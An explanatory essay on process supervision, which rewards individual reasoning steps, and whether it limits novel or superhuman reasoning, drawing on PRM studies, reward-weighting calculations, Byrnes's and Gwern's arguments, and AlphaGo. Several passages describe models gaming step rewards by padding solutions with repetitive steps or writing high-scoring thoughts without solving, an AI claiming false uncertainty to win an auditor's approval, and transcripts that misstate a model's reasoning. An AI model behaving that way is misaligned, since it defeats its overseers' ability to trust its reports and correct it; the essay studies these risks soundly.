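# Process supervision as a limit on novel and superhuman reasoning

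## Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In process supervision, a person or a program scores the individual steps of an AI model's reasoning, and training makes well-scored steps more likely. Outcome supervision scores only the result, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. When researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two on math problems in 2022 and 2023, process supervision did as well or better on final answers. It also appealed to people worried about safety, because it rewards reasoning that a person has read and approved.

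Rewarding individual steps also raises a worry, because a judge can reward only the steps it recognizes as good. If a model finds a sound method that the judge does not recognize, the judge may give it a low score, and the model may learn to stop using it. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, how much harm it does and whether better judges could prevent it.

### One equation, scored two ways

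A language model writes text one piece at a time, giving a probability to every piece that could come next. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy because it determines what to write next. The policy writes many attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought (the working before the final answer), and each attempt receives a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-reward text more probable and low-reward text less probable, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can happen on a method that no person taught it. If that method earns reward, the model will use it more.

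Take the equation 3(x + 2) = 21, whose answer is 5, and three attempts at it.

| Attempt | Steps | Reward for the answer | Scores for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + 2 = 7; x = 5 | 1 | right, right |
| B | 3x + 2 = 21; 3x = 15; x = 5 | 1 | wrong, wrong, right |
| C | 3x + 6 = 21; 3x = 15; x = 3 | 0 | right, right, wrong |

Attempt B forgets to multiply the 2 by 3, then miscalculates 21 minus 2 as 15. The errors cancel, so outcome supervision rewards B as much as A. Attempt C is correct until the last division and gets no reward. A step judge (the person, trained model or proof checker that scores the steps) would catch B's errors and give C credit for two lines out of three. This hardly matters on a three-line problem, but in a forty-line solution the step scores show where the mistake is, which can't be learned from a wrong final answer alone.

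### Where step scores come from

The first judges of reasoning steps were people. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and published them as the PRM800K data set. Their labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them toward one path.

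Those labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution. Every other step was negative, so under this definition a correct step whose computation is hard to check counts as negative.

People are too slow and too expensive to score every step of a training run, so researchers train a process reward model (PRM) to do it. A PRM learns from step labels to give each step of a new solution a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the step is good. To compare whole solutions, researchers have to combine these scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. Three steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.09, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Multiplication also slightly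 penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

A cheaper method labels steps without human judgment. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, a second model (the "completer") finishes the solution eight times from that step. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

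In the equation above, most completions from C's second line, 3x = 15, should reach 5, so the step might get a soft label of 7/8 and a hard label of 1. From B's first line, 3x + 2 = 21, correct algebra leads to 19/3. But if one completion in eight makes a second error that cancels the first, as B did, the soft label is 1/8 and the hard label is again 1, even though the step is wrong. Conversely, a sound step gets 0 on both labels if the model completing it cannot reach the answer from there, and this error matters more for the dispute over novel reasoning. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes such labels as often very noisy and highly sensitive to the model that does the completing. The labels also require a known answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

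Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, catalogue dozens of mixtures and variants of these methods, including schemes that use human annotators only where automatic labels are uncertain. In one common variant, a language model labels the steps. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, gave such a model the correct answer and written definitions adapted from those of Lightman and colleagues, which included "unverifiable" among the grounds for a bad mark. In a small manual check, they agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was correct and 70% of its verdicts that one contained an error. When they removed both the definitions and the answer, agreement on the solutions the model had earlier passed as correct fell from 83% to 7%. Because they removed the two together, the test cannot show which mattered more, but a model that needs the correct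 answer to judge steps is of limited use on problems nobody has solved.

Still, *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels in this line of work come mostly from human annotators or from sampled completions.

### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They trained one model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers, and another to imitate solutions written by people. They counted imitation as a process-based method because the written solutions supply every step. The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. This gap is only suggestive, because the raters judging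 the steps often disagreed and the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap.

In one of the bad solutions, the model had to calculate how many face masks a character uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. It multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again to get the correct answer, 12, but along the way it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". Rewarding only the final answer does not penalize this error.

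The team also ran reinforcement learning on step scores. At each step the policy generated 96 candidates, a PRM picked the best, and the solution continued from it. The policy then learned from the finished solutions. Final-answer error fell to 12.9% and reasoning error to 3.8%. But a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct did just as well in place of the PRM, with errors of 12.7% and 3.4%. Its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer-based labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and warned that this might be specific to math, where incorrect steps seldom lead to correct answers.

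Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger base model (GPT-4), many more labels and a harder problem set, MATH. They had the model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared ways of choosing among them. Taking the most common answer solved 69.6% of the problems. An outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, solved 72.4%, and the PRM solved 78.2%. The two reward models had learned from different data, which makes the comparison less clear, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same data, with the large PRM supplying the labels.

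Some safety methods make a model less capable, and people in the field call this loss an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it made the model more capable. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), repeated this claim with the qualification "at least in the math domain". It also described process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

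The experiment did not test that, because Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to choose among solutions the model had already written and deliberately did not train the solver by reinforcement learning. When a PRM wrongly rejects a good solution during selection, at most one answer to one problem is lost, and the solver is still as able to write such a solution again. When the same score serves as a reward, it changes what the solver will write in future. The 78.2% is good evidence that a PRM trained on step labels can recognize correct solutions in school and competition math, but weak evidence about what happens to a model trained on that PRM's scores.

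*Math-Shepherd* comes closer, since Wang and colleagues did use step scores as rewards. Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH when it received a reward at the end of each step, and to 31.3% when an outcome reward model gave it one only at the end of the response. The order was the same on GSM8K. So step rewards can beat outcome rewards in reinforcement learning too, at least for small models on problems with well-known methods. But most popular reinforcement learning frameworks still give a single reward for the whole response, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). One reason for caution, described in *VeriGate* (2026), is that a policy trained on a PRM's scores can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws.

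### Four properties of a step

A "good step" can mean one that is valid, useful or familiar to the labeler. A fourth attempt at the equation might read, "Try x = 4. That gives 18, which is 3 short. Raising x by 1 adds 3, so x = 5." Each line is valid, meaning that it follows from what came before, and the lines are useful, meaning that they bring the solution closer. But a labeler who learned to solve equations by rearranging them might mistake this for guesswork because the method is unfamiliar, even though that doesn't affect whether it works.

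Readability is separate from validity, usefulness and familiarity. A model could compress the textbook solution into "21|3→7|−2→5", which uses a valid, useful and familiar method, but a reader would have to work out what it means. The line "multiply both sides by 2, so 6(x + 2) = 42" is valid, familiar and readable, but it doesn't help solve the equation.

Familiarity and readability depend on who is reading a step, while validity does not. In practice, usefulness also varies if it is tested by whether one particular completer can finish the solution. The labels described above combine these properties in different proportions. PRM800K's positive label requires a step to be valid, useful and easy to check. A *Math-Shepherd* label leaves out validity and measures usefulness to the completer. Combining the properties does little harm for ordinary school math, because the valid steps are mostly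 familiar and readable as well. Lightman and colleagues found that, when they multiplied the scores, counting neutral steps as good rather than bad changed the results by less than a percentage point.

A solution can also be rare even though its steps are familiar. One example that Lightman and colleagues chose is a trigonometry problem that the solver got right in only 0.1% of its attempts, by applying several identities in an order that was far from obvious. The PRM ranked a valid solution first. That is impressive, but the identities were standard, and a judge who knows them can check each line without having foreseen the sequence. The example doesn't show how the PRM would have scored a line that relied on an idea absent from its training data.

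The limit claim holds that step judges keep a model from learning valid methods that the judges do not recognize. This happens through false rejection, when a judge gives a valid step a low score. If a method's steps are rejected consistently enough during training, the policy almost stops trying the method, no matter how good the answers it would have led to. Uesato and colleagues gave chip design as an example of what might be at stake. An algorithm can optimize a chip's layout against measured power consumption and area without anyone understanding why the layout is good. Supervising the same work step by step would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design, and would presumably favor layouts that experts already find sensible.

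Some people think the limit is real and severe. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued that if people must approve an advanced AI's proposals without seeing how they turn out, the loss of capability is "potentially infinite", though he allowed that the argument may not apply to language models. Others think the limit is real but worth accepting, because a model confined to steps that people endorse has less opportunity to gain from conduct they would have forbidden. Holden Karnofsky's version of process supervision, which Byrnes was criticizing, aims for that kind of modest protection. A third group expects to raise the limit or get around it by giving judges better tools or easier questions. Ought, a research organization that built its work on process supervision, proposed in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) to break long tasks into short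 pieces that a person could judge separately.

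## How a step penalty can remove a correct method

Suppose a model has two ways to solve a certain kind of problem. Method A is familiar and reaches the correct answer 60% of the time. Method B is valid but strange to the step judge, and it reaches the correct answer 90% of the time. The judge's scores average 0.95 for A's steps and 0.40 for B's. A common recipe adds the two kinds of reward together, with a weight λ (lambda) on the step scores:

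reward = success + λ × approval

Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and approval is the average step score. Setting λ = 0 gives outcome supervision, under which B earns 0.90 on average and A earns 0.60. Raising λ helps A more than B, so B's lead of 0.30 shrinks by 0.55λ and disappears when λ reaches about 0.55. Above that, A earns more than B, although it fails four times as often.

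No attempt at B gets a negative score, but a low score still works as a penalty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, samples a group of attempts at one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. At λ = 1, the average is about 1.55 when almost all attempts in a group use A. A B attempt that reaches the correct answer earns about 1.40, so training discourages it.

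Designers could avoid this by setting λ to zero, but then the model would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because their outcome rewards are equal. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which trained a model to persuade, describes this as the danger of too little weight on steps. With too much weight, a signal that ignores the outcome dominates training. The nominal λ can also be a misleading measure of how much the step rewards affect training. In that system, at λ = 1, the step rewards varied only 8.6% as much as the outcome rewards but made up 27.1% of the learning signal, because the algorithm rescaled only one of the two kinds of reward.

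*SCRIBE* (2026) tested different weights on step rewards in a small tool-using model. With 30% of the weight on steps and 70% on outcomes, the model scored 63.3 on the AIME 2025 math competition. It scored 51.7 with either 10% or 50% on steps, and 33.4 with 70%. A moderate weight therefore helped, while the fall at 70% fits the example. But the fall doesn't show that a valid method disappeared, because putting more weight on steps also left less reward for correct answers.

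### The starting policy

Which method earns more is only part of the story, because many recipes also charge the model for moving away from its starting policy. The charge is a number β (beta) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the formula for the policy that does best once this charge is included. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the choice between A and B is treated as a single decision, with R_A and R_B as the average rewards, the rescaling cancels out:

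trained odds of B against A = starting odds × exp((R_B − R_A)/β)

Suppose the model initially uses B in 1% of its attempts, and β is 0.1. With no weight on steps, the difference in reward is 0.30, so the odds of using B grow by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, and B's share rises to 17%. The table also covers other values of λ and a weaker penalty.

| λ | Reward for A | Reward for B | B's share at β = 0.1 | B's share at β = 0.02 |
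|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.02 | 4% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.075 | 1.10 | 1.3% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

At λ = 0.3, B still earns the higher reward, but with β = 0.1 it ends at 4% instead of 17%. So step scores can suppress B well before A's reward exceeds B's. With β = 0.02, the same weight reduces B only a little, and most of the reduction comes close to the point where the two rewards are equal. How much a modest step weight suppresses B therefore depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behavior.

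*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this kind of penalty, any option that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one, so B never disappears entirely. But at 0.08%, B appears in only about one attempt in 1,200. If the model makes 16 attempts per problem, roughly one group in 75 will include B, and training can't reward B in the groups where it doesn't appear. The loss is therefore hard to reverse, even if someone later fixes the judge.

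The calculation holds the model's skill at each method fixed. If training could instead favor each correct solution individually, A's correct solutions would get the same reward as B's, and B would reach only 1.5% at λ = 0. This is because two responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress. A real model probably falls in between, because it can't always predict which attempts will succeed.

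Outcome supervision can remove methods too. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training as moving a fixed stock of probability between methods. Liu proves that if each method is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises average first-try success must lower success on at least one problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models on outcome rewards and saw accuracy collapse late in training as distinct strategies became inaccessible. Step judges therefore aren't responsible for every method that training loses, but a step penalty poses a particular danger because it can remove the method that works better.

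*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which part of this happened. Small models were trained on long decimal sums with a faulty checker that rejected any correct answer containing a common piece of math formatting. The models stopped using the formatting and then learned normally, ending with about the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect checker. The consistent false rejection removed a correct way of writing answers, but this did little harm because the models had an equally good substitute. In the example above, the only substitute for B is 30 percentage points worse.

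Early penalties may do more damage than late ones, because a promising method is often rare at first. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) trained a model to answer questions by querying a database, with deductions for queries that timed out or used invented terms. On three sets of questions, the model scored 1.8 to 5.1 points lower when the deductions applied throughout training than when they applied only in the second stage. The paper suggests that early deductions punish exploratory attempts that might eventually have worked, but it did not test this directly.

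### Combining the step scores

So far, approval has meant the average of a solution's step scores, but Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, and other researchers take the lowest one. A single bad score has very different effects under these rules. Here are two valid 20-step solutions, one of which contains a step that the judge fails to recognize.

| Scores for the 20 steps | Mean | Minimum | Product |
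|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Nineteen at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The unfamiliar step hardly matters if the step scores are averaged, but it decides the result if the solution is scored by their minimum or product. Longer solutions are more likely to contain such a step. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each step and wrongly rejects 10% of valid steps at random. It would accept every step of a valid three-step solution 73% of the time (0.9³), but every step of a valid 20-step solution 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

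A judge's random errors affect every method, and Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that such errors mostly slow learning down. If a judge instead wrongly rejects 10% of steps and those steps are all of one kind, a method that depends on that kind of step always fails, while a method that never uses it always passes. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of steps at random has the same average error rate but would not eliminate a particular method.

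A model can exploit the mean of the step scores. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) averaged the step scores and added the average to the outcome reward, much as in the formula above. The model learned to pad its solutions with repetitive steps that scored well, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on outcomes alone.

Adding up the scores can be worse. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training on summed scores collapsed almost immediately, as the model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Training on the minimum score was much more stable and matched the performance of outcome rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems produced the best model.

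The minimum rule protects against padding, but it makes false rejections more harmful because a step's credit depends on the lowest score still to come. If the judge wrongly rejects an unfamiliar step, the model also learns to avoid the valid steps that led up to it, and gets no credit for finishing well.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to reward steps without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every partial solution a number, called its potential, and rewards each step by the change in potential. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every finished solution has a potential of zero, the total is the same for all solutions to a given problem.

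Suppose the judge's approval serves as the potential and starts at 0.5. B's odd opening lowers it to 0.1, a penalty of 0.4, and finishing lowers it to zero, a further penalty of 0.1. A's opening raises it to 0.95, a reward of 0.45, but finishing lowers it to zero, a penalty of 0.95. Both methods lose 0.5 overall, so B keeps its full lead of 0.30.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this works no matter how wrong the potential is, provided that finished solutions have a potential of zero. Other added rewards don't have this guarantee. Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving toward its goal and lost none for moving away. With a potential, riding in a circle earns nothing, since the cyclist ends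 each loop where it began. The padded solutions in *Beyond Correctness* have a cause similar to that of the circling.

Training may still fail to find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of reward has the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates. The potential can therefore speed up or slow learning, and with a bad one, a model with limited training time might still never discover B. *TACO* (2026) adds that the guarantee is only approximate under GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group.

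A step reward that can't turn the best policy away from B also can't turn it away from a method that people have good reason to forbid, which is a drawback for anyone who wants step scores for oversight.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a related result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for step rewards estimated from final answers. The estimates can come from any policy, even a weak one, that finishes solutions from different points. A step's advantage is how much it changes that policy's average chance of finishing correctly. When a new policy writes the solutions, the advantages of its steps add up, on average, to its success rate minus the original policy's. Since the original policy's success rate is fixed, the new policy with the highest average total advantage also solves the most problems.

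For written solutions, this amounts to an outcome reward plus a potential equal to the old policy's chance of success. The table shows the result for three-step versions of A and B, assuming the old policy is unlikely to continue B correctly.

| Method | Chance at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of the three later chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
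| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Rewarding each step by the old policy's chance of success favors A, because B spends two steps in states from which that policy is unlikely to succeed. Rewarding the change in that chance at each step favors B by 0.3, which equals its lead in accuracy. The difference matters in practice because the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd* estimate the chance rather than the change. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which rewarding the chance selects a policy whose reward is lower than the best policy's by at least a third of the maximum reward.

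The guarantee for advantages requires the learner to know how each step changes the situation, which is easy for text because a step only adds a line to the solution. It also requires that the advantage estimates are accurate on average, that training finds a nearly optimal policy for the estimated rewards, and that the data cover the steps any policy might take.

Coverage is the hardest condition for a new method to meet. If B's key step makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps at that point, and the best policy always takes it, that policy uses the step 10,000 times as often as it appears in the data. The guarantee weakens as this ratio grows, so it is weakest for the novel methods that the limit claim is about.

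Under similar coverage assumptions, Jia and colleagues also prove that learning from recorded outcomes needs about as much data as learning from recorded step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. They suspect any practical advantage of step rewards comes from shortcomings in current algorithms.

So scoring steps does not in itself limit what a model can learn. Advantages favor B over A, but approval favors A once λ is large enough, because the judge's approval measures something other than progress toward a correct answer. Some of the gap between approval and progress may be error, which a more capable judge could reduce, but some may be preference. A judge could apply Lightman and colleagues' labeling rules perfectly and still mark B down for being hard to check.

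## The case that step supervision limits capability

People who think the limit is severe object mainly to requiring approval before the results are known, and less to careless judges. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call such approval "prejudgement", where an expert decides whether an AI's action is good without measuring its consequences. They argue that relying on it usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the AI can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

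They want rewards to come from consequences instead, including consequences that people report. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe is making a prediction. The essay also argues that an AI that learned to reason from human experts 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one that learned 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond those ways of thinking by running experiments, and a judge from either period might well have marked down the reasoning that replaced them.

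Silver and Sutton cite Lightman and colleagues' work as an example of reinforcing steps that match human examples. This description is loose, because the labelers did not compare the steps with human-written solutions. A judge who checks whether a step is correct can approve one that nobody has written before. Step supervision should therefore limit capability most where judges can't assess correctness directly and have to rely on what usually works.

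### Approval without consequences

Byrnes gives a more detailed version of the objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He is responding to Karnofsky's proposal, in which a step is much bigger than a line of algebra. The AI thinks for a limited time with no access to the outside world, then proposes an action, such as sending an email. In a small fraction of cases, an auditor pauses the run and judges how reasonable the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. Training then adjusts only what the AI did since its last proposal. The thinking can be unreadable, because the auditor scores only the proposal.

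In the formula for methods A and B, this removes success from the reward and leaves only approval. Nothing that happens after the AI sends an email affects its reward. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, before every email, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge them on how good the email looks. Even a lazy or selfish employee normally expects to deal with the reply, but this AI has no reason to care about it except insofar as the auditor might foresee it.

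Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The project might need that question answered, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design and metallurgy. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor had run it personally, unless each audit repeats much of the work done so far. An audit must also favor a good proposal over a vast number of others that look similar.

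In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI working on cheaper LiDAR (laser-based distance sensing for cars) asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on how unsure the AI is. Suppose a mistake would cost the project $10,000 and the document would prevent it. The purchase is worth making if the chance of a mistake is 5%, because it saves $500 on average, but not if the chance is 1%, because it then saves only $100. The auditor sees the same request in both cases. If such requests score well, an AI that already knows the answer could claim to be unsure, and auditors can check only whether they would be unsure in its place. Training would therefore favor research that looks useful to the auditor over research that the AI needs. Tools that measure the AI's uncertainty from its internals would solve this,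 but Byrnes assumes that nobody has them.

Some good actions also have reasons that people can't follow. If an action is good because of something the AI understands about the world and the auditor doesn't, an audit in advance will tend to rule it out. Byrnes thinks slow, thorough audits with help from other AIs would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

Byrnes calls the cost "potentially infinite" to mean that an advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. The argument concerns an AI that builds a model of the world, plans with it and keeps learning by trial and error, roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, so it may not apply to language models. In 2023, Byrnes also thought the cost for existing systems might be zero or negative, because they weren't very good at figuring things out, and worried that all of these complaints might have good answers.

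One possible answer is that a language model learns from a lot of human text before any auditor sees its work. Many of its proposals will be sensible from the start, so the auditor's approval only has to steer it. That makes an infinite penalty implausible for language models, except for abilities that human text can't teach. The strength of the argument from context also depends on the task. A judge checking a line of a written proof can find almost everything needed in the problem and the lines above it, whereas much of the context for a year-long engineering project is in test results, abandoned designs and conversations that the auditor never saw. Byrnes's case is therefore much stronger against audits of long projects than against step labels on math problems.

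### Capable, faithful and readable

The writer Gwern argues that under process supervision, a developer can have any two of three goals, but not all three: superhuman capability, transcripts that record the model's real reasoning, and transcripts that people can read. If a model is superhuman and its transcript is accurate, people can't fully follow it. If the transcript is accurate and readable, the model is using human concepts, along with their flaws. If a superhuman model produces a readable transcript, the transcript simplifies or misstates how the model reached its answer.

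Gwern illustrates this with chess endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Computers build them by working backward from the end of the game, and a program that follows them plays those positions perfectly. But there may be no short reason why one rook move wins and a similar one only draws. A commentator could say that the winning move brings the rook into play, but the full reason is a tree of moves and replies too large for anyone to read. A model required to justify every such move in a few sentences would have to play worse or make up its justifications.

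The endgame table shows that some correct decisions have no short explanation, but a decision can be checked without one. Each entry in the table follows from the entries for positions one move away, so a computer can check the whole table step by step even though nobody understands it. The trilemma is therefore a bigger problem for a judge who has to understand why a step is good than for one who only has to confirm that it is valid. Endgame tables are also an extreme case, because they are mostly brute fact, whereas mathematicians write proofs to convince a reader. How much the trilemma limits capability depends on how much superhuman work resembles these tables rather than proofs.

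Gwern expects the conflict to appear only around the human level, with models becoming more humanlike as they approach it and less so afterward. One commenter in the same discussion accepted the loss of superhuman capability, arguing that people will eventually want superhuman systems but don't need them in the near term, including for a huge amount of AI safety research. A safe human-level system might then be a good improvement on the status quo. This works only if developers refrain from building more capable systems when they could, a situation the commenter found scary but not impossible.

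### Training on answers alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what a model explores. It therefore trained a language model called R1-Zero without the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

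The hypothesis is about human demonstrations, which constrain a model more tightly than step labels do. A model that imitates a worked solution learns to write similar solutions, while a step judge can approve any route whose steps it recognizes as sound. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a different reason for avoiding PRMs. It reports that learned reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking (getting a high reward by behavior the designers did not want) in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power. Step supervision would limit capability if judges rejected good steps, which is a different problem from reward hacking, where they accept bad ones.

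R1-Zero's success doesn't test the hypothesis either. It shows that a model can learn to reason well without a round of training on demonstrations, but not that demonstrations would have held it back. The habits it developed, such as checking its work and trying other approaches, would also be familiar to any math teacher. Its working was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but that doesn't make its methods new. DeepSeek tried to correct the mixing in the later R1 model with a reward for keeping to one language.

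### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known evidence that experts might reject superhuman steps comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, the professional player Fan Hui says that the move went against all conventional teaching. A match commentator checked the screens in case there had been a mistake.

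The 1 in 10,000 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it estimates how often people would play the move, not how often experts would reject it once they saw it. Google gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee found and which led to his only win. The commentator's reaction is stronger evidence, because it suggests that an expert judge would at least have hesitated. Hesitation can be enough to discourage a method, as it was for method B, whose steps scored 0.40.

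AlphaGo surpassed human players even though it started by learning from human games. The version that beat Lee first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, also started from human games and went far beyond human play, beating top professionals 60–0. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and beat Master by 89 games to 11. DeepMind (2017) credited Zero's strength to its freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". Starting from human games may well have made Master weaker, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

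Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human moves. They measured how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had played.

| Network | Training | Agreement with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

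The self-taught program was beating the imitator within 24 hours of training, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. So a player can become stronger without agreeing more with experts, and rewarding agreement would have favored the weaker player.

The difference in agreement is small, however. AlphaGo Zero disagreed with professionals on about half of their moves, and the imitator, a weaker player, disagreed on 46%. *A ceiling for human expertise*, a blog post about these results, infers from AlphaGo Zero's disagreement that top players make suboptimal moves at least half the time, but much of the disagreement probably comes from positions with several reasonable moves. There is similar overlap in chess. AlphaZero, a later program that also taught itself, independently discovered and frequently played the 12 most popular human openings, according to *Mastering Chess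 and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

An expert judge might therefore have approved most of these programs' moves. The limit could still do harm, because a program's advantage could depend on a few strange moves in each game, and a judge who rejected only those moves would remove the advantage.

Gwern says that agreement between the Go programs and human experts rose as the programs improved and fell once they had surpassed people. The final percentages don't show a fall, since AlphaGo Zero's 40-day network agreed with professionals slightly more often than its 3-day network did. The two networks differ in size, and agreement could still have peaked and declined within either run. But the 3-day run ended at 49.0%, and *A ceiling for human expertise* puts the best agreement at about 50%, so any decline by the end of that run was only about one point.

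Gwern's pattern does appear in particular sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play. After 47 hours it favored one of these, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation. Human players learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training. A teacher who expected it to progress like a human might have marked it down for missing them.

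### From Go to other work

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo on human approval. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn to predict their preferences, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expects that this would not have produced anything interesting, partly because a person's impression of a position is a poor substitute for winning. AlphaGo would also soon find bad positions that the reward model scored highly, which would weaken its play even if the judges never rejected a good move.

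AlphaGo Zero did learn from feedback on every move, but the feedback came from a search program. Before each move, the search explored 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to decide which were promising. The network then learned to match the weight the search gave each move and to predict who would win. The search made the network much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated it at 3,055 Elo alone and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Because the search used the latest network, the feedback improved as the network did. Go therefore gives a reason to worry about scoring steps by standards that come from human convention and stay fixed while the model improves, but not a reason to avoid scoring steps altogether.

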